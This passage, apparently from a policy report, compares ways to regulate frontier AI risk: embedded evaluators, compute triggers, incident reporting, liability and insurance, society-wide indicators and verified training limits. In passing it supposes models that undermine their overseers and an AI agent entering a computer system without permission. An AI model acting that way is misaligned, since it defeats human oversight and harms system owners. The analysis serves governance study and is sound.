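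Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) carries CNBC reporting that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn. The company said they had violated policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal may tell evaluators less, and an access agreement can't easily prevent that.

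AI safety has no equivalent of the accounting rules that auditors use to check company accounts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. This works well for a claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use of this model", which one unmonitored project would disprove, but badly for "the risk is acceptable". It also lets a developer protect itself by claiming little, so a regulator would have to specify some claims that every company must make.

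The public sees only what evaluators are allowed to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, but METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information. At a minimum, it would be useful to let evaluators state what they couldn't check and what the company had removed.

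As long as a company gives evaluators access voluntarily, it can narrow or end that access. thezvi notes that OpenAI presents its agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger promise. A law could solve this by making access compulsory and giving evaluators the right to report to a regulator. The duty would be fairly easy to enforce, because evaluators would know immediately if a company refused them access.

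Embedded evaluators could look for misuse by insiders and for models that undermine their overseers. They couldn't see much of how different companies' systems interact or what happens in society after release.

### Compute and company size

A law that requires audits must still specify who needs one. It can do this by computing power or company size, without a capability test. Koessler and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, would use training compute only as a first filter, as Biden's 2023 executive order did. The order required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to notify the government before development, share their safety test results, and report who held the weights and how the weights were protected.

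A developer can calculate its training compute from its own records. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from a data centre's chips and electricity use, but they can't easily tell how much of the computing went into one model. A company might also avoid a compute threshold by staying just below it, or by using a large model to train a small one that is nearly as good. Revenue and research spending are harder to disguise because companies already have to report them to tax authorities and often to investors.

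Company size is a crude filter too. In 2018 the US raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced its strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion shortly before it failed in 2023. Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping the power to apply the rules to a smaller company, as the European Commission can for AI models.

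These triggers cover an excluded pathway only if they activate a duty that addresses it. A trigger based on the company suits dangers that no single model creates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* already assesses whole companies at regular intervals rather than at each new release. A law could similarly require a large developer to study how thousands of copies of its agents behave together, or to record what its executives ask its most powerful models to do.

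### Incident reporting

A law can require companies to report events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission. California's current definition of a reportable incident is narrower and mostly requires serious harm or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broader law could include near misses. The regulator would then have to prove only that the event happened and that the company knew about it but didn't report it in time.

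Most of the evidence is in the company's own logs, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to examine them closely. Aviation addresses this reluctance by giving pilots a reason to report. NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Victims and whistleblowers provide another check, because an intrusion into someone else's system leaves traces that the developer doesn't control.

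AI companies could receive similar protection for near misses, but not for incidents that injure someone or that they tried to hide. Koessler and colleagues add that data on near misses and small harms would improve risk estimates, so reporting could eventually make risk thresholds more reliable.

Incident reports could reveal failures involving many AI systems, especially if several companies each reported their side of the same event. They could also expose manipulation campaigns. But they would almost completely miss the gradual loss of human influence, since a company that replaces one more department with software has no incident to report.

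### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law applies when harm occurs. The injured person normally has to prove that the developer was at fault, or that the product was defective, and that this caused the loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes this easier by covering software and by letting courts presume a defect or a causal link. A court can do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely enough to be true.

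A catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay, so the threat of liability is weakest for the worst harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened, while it could still afford to. A court would still have to estimate how close the smaller harm came to a disaster, which brings back much of the uncertainty in Righetti's figures.

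Weil would also require insurance. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent from nuclear power. Plant operators must carry private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second fund after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability. Checking whether a company has a policy is very easy, but pricing the policy is much harder. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his example at about $100 billion. At the same value per death, his range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths corresponds to roughly $10 billion to $2.5 trillion a year.

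Insurers would therefore need the same estimates that regulators lack. But an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, while a developer may gain from doing so. Insurers might demand better safeguards or refuse to cover the worst cases. If they refused, the government would have to either ban the activity or carry the risk itself, as it partly does for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry pays.

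Liability could cover a market crash that many AI agents caused together, if the law let victims sue any major contributor for the whole loss. Liability would do little for people who gradually lose influence, because courts don't generally treat being replaced by a cheaper competitor as a legal injury, and no single developer would have caused their loss of influence.

### Society-wide indicators

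For those slower changes, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. would monitor society as well as models, and outsiders could see the results in published statistics. But if an indicator reached a worrying level, no company would have broken a rule and there would be nobody to sue.

Financial regulation offers a possible way round this. Under the Basel III banking rules, regulators compare lending across an economy with its long-term trend. If lending rises more than two percentage points above the trend, the accompanying guidance suggests that every bank hold additional capital, even if no bank is at fault, and the amount grows as the gap widens. The indicator describes the whole economy, but the duty falls on each bank, whose accounts a supervisor can check.

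An AI law could copy this structure. For example, if AI systems did most of the deciding in more than a set share of major corporate decisions, the law might require every large company to keep people in charge of certain decisions or to pay a higher tax on AI revenue. The tax would be much easier to enforce. A company could meet the first rule by having a manager click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, and an inspector would struggle to show that the manager hadn't really decided.

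Bank regulators also largely agree on why too much lending is dangerous, and they have long records of past crises. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much automated decision-making is too much. National regulators can depart from the Basel guide, and a government that benefits from automation would have a strong incentive to depart from a similar guide on automation.

### Verified limits on training

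Governments could instead agree to limit the computing power anyone may use in a training run. Each country would have to show that its developers had stayed below the limit.

A large training run is hard to hide at today's scale. If a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for training, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds of chip time, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Inspectors could look for shipments of advanced chips and for data centres that use a lot of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking what the chips were doing by having them occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched it.

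Better algorithms would make enforcement harder. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the same ability would take about 3,600 chips after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit for it to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

A country could also cheat in secret. In Iraq, nuclear inspectors checked the sites that the government had declared while it ran a weapons programme elsewhere. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only to countries that accept it. Verification can be useful even if it misses some small violations, as long as large ones are likely enough to be discovered that each country can safely comply.

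Training limits address pressure from rivals more directly than the other alternatives do. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because others might not stop, and a verified limit would remove much of that concern. It would do less about existing models, which companies could still use to replace workers and campaigns could still use for persuasion.

### When wider reach costs enforceability

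A rule that covers more pathways to harm is harder to enforce when someone has to show that one company caused a diffuse result. A risk threshold that counted displaced workers, or a lawsuit over lost political influence, would require proving a link that courts and regulators don't know how to establish.

Enforcement is much easier when the duty concerns the company's conduct. An inspector can check whether a company keeps records of what its executives do with its models as easily as whether it keeps records of its hacking tests. Requiring records of executives' use would therefore extend the law to the concentration of power without making compliance harder to prove. But these records would only help others notice an abuse, and stopping it would require another rule and someone independent enough to apply it.

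Training limits apply widely and rely on things that inspectors can partly observe, but they need the consent of governments that may expect to gain by refusing.

| Alternative | What triggers the duty | Who must prove what | What an outsider can observe | Excluded pathway it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | An estimate above a set limit | The developer, that the risk is below the limit | The published estimate and its assumptions | Any in principle; few slow ones in practice |
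| Safety cases | Training, use or release | The developer, that the system is safe enough | The argument, if published | Insider misuse, if the regulator asks about it |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A date every three to six months | Anthropic explains its own judgement; nobody outside must accept it | A redacted report, sometimes with an outside review | Some concentration of power |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | An agreement now; company size under a possible law | The evaluator, that a safety claim is true or false | Findings, subject to redaction | Concentration of power inside a developer |
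| Compute or company size | Training operations, revenue or spending | The regulator, that the company is above the limit | Accounts; rough estimates of compute | None alone; depends on the attached duty |
| Incident reporting | A harmful event or near miss | The regulator, that the company knew and didn't report | Traces at victims; whistleblowers' accounts | Failures among many systems; some manipulation |
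| Liability | Harm to a person or property | The claimant, fault or defect and causation, unless the law eases this | Court evidence | Some failures among many systems |
| Compulsory insurance | Company size or type of activity | The developer, that it has cover | The policy, if the law requires disclosure | The same harms as liability |
| Society-wide indicators | A statistic above a set level | The government, that the level has been reached; then each company, that it complied | Published statistics | Gradual loss of influence; accumulative collapse |
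| Verified training limits | A training run above an agreed size | Each country, that its developers complied | Chips, electricity use and inspection results | Pressure from rivals |
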